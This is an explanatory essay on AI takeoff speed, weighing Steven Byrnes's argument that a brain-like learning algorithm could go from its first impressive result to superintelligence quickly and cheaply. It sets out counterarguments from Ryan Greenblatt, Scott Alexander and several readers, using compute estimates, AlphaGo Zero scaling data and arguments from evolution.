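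Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", which he locates in the cortex. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what its six or so layers do. Anyone with a correct and complete theory could write a program that sees, speaks, plans and does science, but the existing simulations are toy models. Byrnes infers that the cortex runs a learning algorithm nobody has worked out yet.

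A system with this core wouldn't need much of the work that AI companies now do. Byrnes thinks that neither people nor other AI systems would have to adapt it to each new use. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot learns how within hours. Economists, by contrast, tend to assume that people will have to adapt AI to each new use, and many AI researchers assume that AI systems will take over that work.

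He rejects the objection that somebody would have found such a valuable idea by now, arguing that simple things can be hard to find. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework. His other example is the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers that has long carried a million-dollar prize. This example is weaker because nobody knows whether its proof will be simple.

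Some readers doubted that the cortex does anything so different from current AI. One, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (structures beneath the cortex that help choose actions), thought the cortex does roughly the same kind of thing as a transformer. If so, the missing part is elsewhere in the brain, and developers could add it to a language model. Discovering it might still be a key insight, but it would improve systems that already work fairly well.

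### Two weeks of training and thirty years of work

Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system from scratch will take a thousandth of the compute used to train the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so his guess implies at most 2 × 10²². He thinks one gaming GPU could do it, perhaps over many months, but researchers would more likely use about ten H100s, a common data-centre chip, and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s perform at most about 10¹⁶ operations a second, so 2 × 10²² operations would take them at least 23 days, which roughly agrees with his estimate.

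He bases this guess on his views about what the brain computes. Some other estimates are higher, such as Greenblatt's figure for the computation in a human lifetime, which is 15 times as high.

Byrnes also expects that getting from the new paradigm's first impressive result to superintelligence will take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the same step takes millions of person-years. He starts counting only when the new kind of AI helps with AI research, opens up large markets or otherwise persuades many people that it leads to general AI. Before that, he expects it to resemble probabilistic programming today, which has enthusiastic supporters and a few commercial uses but which most people ignore. Getting out of that stage could take many years of hard work.

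Byrnes expects so little work afterwards partly because the new systems won't learn by imitation. A language model gets most of its ability from imitating human text, so it quickly acquires much of what people know, and Byrnes thinks its ability naturally levels off near there. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. If it can reach human understanding that way, he sees nothing to stop it from going further.

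Byrnes contrasts how people and language models learn language. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language with its own grammar, whereas a language model trained on text without grammar wouldn't start to write grammatically. A reader replied by citing a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which simulated agents learning to cooperate developed a simple language without any human text. But those agents weren't learning to predict text, so the experiment fits Byrnes's view that how a system learns matters a great deal.

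Byrnes also can't see what would slow progress down. Progress after the first impressive result would be gradual only if something held the system back from superintelligence and people could remove it only slowly. A shortage of neurons, speed or copies wouldn't do this, because developers can add all of them quickly. If researchers get stuck on a detail, he expects them to find the answer among some 100,000 neuroscience papers. Those papers would become much more useful once somebody understood the brain's general method, so there would be an overhang of knowledge as well as hardware.

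Self-improvement isn't necessary for any of this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rough formula in 2014:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power/recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People who expect AI to accelerate its own development usually think that recalcitrance will be high and rising, but that optimisation power will rise faster. Byrnes thinks that recalcitrance will be low once the new paradigm works at all, and that an ordinary research team could therefore make very rapid progress.

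### Greenblatt's reply

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt says that even if language models don't reach AGI and a new paradigm is coming, he expects people to build an incomplete, wasteful version of it first. He expects them to combine this version with language models and run it on enormous clusters, because they will already have them. He thinks that more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research.

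He also names computation as a bottleneck, because the first version might need 1,000 times as much as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. By his estimate of lifetime computation, that is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or 15 times what it took to train GPT-4. Researchers would then have to find a thousandfold improvement to match the brain's efficiency.

Language models give some idea of how long that could take. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates how fast the compute needed for an ability falls after someone first achieves it. Despite the title, its overall estimate for the next year is about a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

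| Efficiency gain per year | Time to become 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10 years |
| 20-fold | 2.3 years |
| 200-fold | 1.3 years |

Even at the middle rate, the transition would take slightly longer than Byrnes's maximum of two years. But these rates are for language models, and progress with another kind of system could be much faster or slower.

Greenblatt thinks a paradigm with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but researchers took many years to get from the basic idea to current systems.

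Greenblatt also expects developers to train a brain-like system partly on human data, even if brains learn differently, because this would give useful results earlier and at a lower level of ability. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something puzzling and asks what he means. A device in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would hinder her understanding, though Byrnes accepts that learning to *predict* Bob is useful. Greenblatt answers that it doesn't matter what this use of human data is called, as long as it makes the system's progress through the human range of ability smoother.

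Greenblatt is probably right that developers would find some use for human data. But the data could also speed up the transition from irrelevant to superintelligent, since an efficient learner would have a whole civilisation's writing to learn from as soon as it could understand it.

Byrnes also thinks a system that relied on imitation would do no better than language models, and his prediction covers only the period after the new paradigm does impressive things that language models can't. This restriction protects the prediction, but it makes the predicted jump smaller as language models improve, because a new system has to do more to impress anyone and so starts closer to superintelligence. If language models already did most office work, going from slightly better than them to superintelligence would be a much smaller jump than Byrnes describes, even if it took only a few months.

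### From skilled to superhuman at Go

Byrnes compares brain-like AI with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman takes very little more.

Greenblatt tried to measure the second part. He assumes that a skilled player is 2 standard deviations above the median player, which is roughly the top 2%. If 100,000 to a million people play seriously, the best of them is about 4.5 standard deviations above the median. He counts a program as strongly superhuman if it is 3 standard deviations above the best player, or 7.5 above the median. A program therefore has to gain 5.5 standard deviations to go from skilled to strongly superhuman.

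Between hours 15 and 40 of one AlphaGo Zero training run, the program's rating rose from 2,400, around the level of the world's thousandth-best player, to 4,000, somewhat above the best player. That is about 1.9 standard deviations for 2.7 times as much compute, or over 4 for each tenfold increase. Greenblatt thinks this rate is too high, because comparing two moments within one run can exaggerate progress. A larger version seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. He estimates 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, and 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from skilled to strongly superhuman.

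If a tenfold increase brings s standard deviations, the factor is 10^(5.5/s).

| Gain from ten times the compute | Compute needed to gain 5.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times as much |
| 2 | 560 times |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times |

The bottom row uses the lower return that Greenblatt expects from general AI around the level of the best humans. He discusses that stage in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which he calls more speculative and confusing than his usual work. Applying one rate to the whole distance is also a bit artificial.

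How much a 300-fold increase in compute would slow anybody down depends on how much the skilled system needs. If it takes 2 × 10²² operations, as Byrnes expects, then 300 times as much is 6 × 10²⁴. That is less than a third of what GPT-4 took, so a large company could begin the run the same week. If the skilled system takes 3 × 10²⁶, the larger run would need 9 × 10²⁸, far more than any company can manage. If companies' compute grew fourfold each year, a 300-fold increase would take about four years.

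Greenblatt also points out that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and that programs that relied on human games and rules of thumb got fairly close to the best players. Byrnes replies that those older programs correspond to language models, which are already in the human range in many respects, and that AlphaGo and its successors correspond to the new paradigm.

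But Greenblatt says the comparison then implies a very different future from the one Byrnes expects. Language models would automate a substantial share of human work first, and the new paradigm would overtake the best people over a year or two while using vast computing resources. That is a good objection, because DeepMind trained these programs with far more computing power than a gaming computer has.

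### Did every part of the brain have to be useful?

Another reader used evolution to argue against Byrnes. Natural selection does a *local search*, which means it makes small changes and keeps those that help immediately, so it can't accumulate parts that are useless until the last one is in place. The brain's algorithm should therefore consist of many innovations (the reader's example was 20) that each brought some benefit. Researchers might find a few of them and have an AI that was extremely expensive to run, or no more capable than an unskilled worker, and then need a long time to find the rest.

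The same reader acknowledged a weakness in this argument. One of the 20 gains could supply most of the value, even if each of the others helped a little. Each small step in evolution also occurred in animals that already had the results of earlier steps. A change that helped a working brain may do nothing by itself, and later changes may have come to depend on it.

A second reader pointed out that people who copy a brain don't have to follow evolution's order. Engineers developed the steam engine by improving cruder engines that worked. But someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

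The effect of copying in the wrong order can be large. Suppose a finished brain has n parts and can't work without k of them, and researchers work out the parts in random order. On average, they will have all the essential ones after finding

k(n + 1)/(k + 1)

parts. With 20 parts, of which 5 are essential, that is 17.5. The system does nothing for most of the project and starts working when only two or three parts are left, much as Byrnes predicts. With a single essential part, the average is 10.5, so half of the work would still remain. These numbers are invented, and real researchers wouldn't have to copy blindly. They could use an existing method, perhaps a language model, to stand in for a part they hadn't understood.

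The second reader also suggested that rat brains might already contain all the fundamental insights. To get from rats to humans, evolution had to supply a bigger brain with blood and protect it from cancer, while a researcher can scale up a model by changing one number and buying more GPUs. If so, AI could still jump even if evolution was gradual, because a rat-level AI would have little commercial value.

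Byrnes doesn't think evolution counts against his claim. He argues that a system without some essential part of the brain would fail to do anything impressive, so people would find that part before his count of 30 person-years begins. The first reader asked why so little work should remain after that point when so much came before it. Byrnes answers that every obstacle to superintelligence he can imagine would also prevent the first impressive result. His estimate therefore depends on what obstacles he can imagine for a system nobody has built.

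### Do small improvements add up?

If researchers usually spend years making a new method hundreds of times more efficient, the slow passage Greenblatt describes is likely. Byrnes asked him what this progress had consisted of in language models, and later gave his own answer in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). Relying heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, he argues that the transformer and training it with the right balance of size and data both mattered enormously. He estimates that other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 have probably raised efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

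He checked this against nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training text | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software that makes better use of the chips | 2.5 |

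Only the last two are improvements in method, and together they amount to a 12.5-fold improvement in seven years. Byrnes expects the series of improvements to be even shorter for brain-like AI, because its abilities wouldn't depend on training data and researchers could test ideas quickly in small, cheap runs.

This is some evidence for his side, but it starts late, with GPT-2, which was already a well-made transformer. Greenblatt is concerned about the first clumsy version of a new method. Byrnes himself thinks that tuning the software could make a sufficiently slapdash early implementation perhaps 20 times as efficient. His count also leaves out changes that made models more useful without making their training more efficient, such as the ability to handle long texts and the training of models to reason. He says he has never trained a language model, and he doesn't consider the comparison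 very strong evidence either way.

### Would progress resume where language models stop?

The blogger Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and still doesn't expect that to change much. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026), he estimates the wait using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last paradigm is a years old, the chance that t more years will pass without a new one is

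a/(a + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of waiting more than nine years for a new paradigm is 50%, and the chance of waiting more than three is 75%. This method is crude because it relies on one interval and on a judgment about which inventions count as paradigms.

More importantly for the shape of progress, he argues that companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. They have now done that, so they could give a new paradigm enormous computers almost at once. He thinks leading companies won't risk switching while language models keep improving. If progress stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, after which scaling will continue from where it left off.

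These claims are hard to reconcile. In the key insight argument, a jump depends on computers being ready, yet Alexander expects the new method to start at the level where the old one stopped and improve at the same rate. That could happen if the new method were only slightly better at first, but if it were a thousand times as efficient, there is no obvious reason it would start at that level.

Competition might keep progress smooth even when the design changes completely, because people tend to adopt a new technology as soon as it is slightly better than the old one. Cars worked nothing like horses, but a driver in 1910 wasn't much better off than a rider. This only works if somebody is using, or at least watching, the new method when it overtakes the old one. Byrnes expects a new paradigm to overtake language models so quickly that its developers may still be testing it, with no product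 on sale, when it becomes superintelligent.

One of Alexander's readers also questioned whether companies are waiting for scaling to fail, since some, such as Sutskever's, already work on alternatives. The more people search now, the more likely they are to notice a weak early version of a new paradigm.

### If AI systems find the insight

AI systems might also search for the new paradigm. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, reports that OpenAI's chief executive is betting on the existence of another architecture that would be as big an improvement as the transformer was over the LSTM. Altman recommends using AI to look for it, according to Marcus, who sees this as a retreat from Altman's earlier claim to know how to build AGI.

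Byrnes expects language models to help only as other research tools do, such as search engines and programming libraries. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives a more general reason to doubt that current AI will do more. Current AI is very good at making predictions within an existing framework, but new paradigms replace the framework with a simpler one. James Clerk Maxwell reduced many separate laws about electricity and magnetism to a few equations, which also predicted waves nobody had detected. A system trained on the measurements of his day might have predicted them all perfectly without discovering radio waves.

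Results from mathematics make it harder to be sure where the limit is. Zvi reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open mathematical problems, using an average of about three hours of computing per problem. OpenAI warns that solutions without machine-checked proofs could contain errors. OpenAI hasn't released the model, but if it is a language model trained to reason, as its predecessors were, Byrnes's claim that such models can't go beyond existing human knowledge is already doubtful, at least in mathematics.

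But mathematicians had already stated those problems, and a computer can check many of the proofs. Nobody can state the problem of finding a new paradigm as precisely. Zvi also says AI systems are good at the kind of research taste that people can measure, which may not include recognizing that an obscure idea deserves five years of work. Testing such an idea can also be expensive if, like the transformer, it looks modest in small experiments.

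Byrnes's own compute estimate makes his doubts about AI researchers less convincing. If a full training run takes ten chips a few weeks, a company with 100,000 chips could run 10,000 candidate algorithms at once and score each of them automatically. Current AI systems are well suited to that sort of search, even if they have no deep understanding of the brain.

They could also shorten the work that follows a discovery. If 1,000 copies each worked ten times as fast as a person and the work divided perfectly, they could do 30 person-years of research in about a day. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Ten two-week training runs in succession take 20 weeks regardless of the number of researchers, so the work after a discovery might take months, rather than the up to two years Byrnes allows.

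Byrnes says he isn't sure he cares whether people or language models find the new paradigm, because he is mainly concerned with the dangers that follow. But who finds it makes a big difference to the size of the jump, because AI systems that could make such a discovery by themselves would already be doing some of the hardest work in AI research. The new paradigm might still bring superintelligence very suddenly, but the world would by then look much less like 2025 than Byrnes expects.
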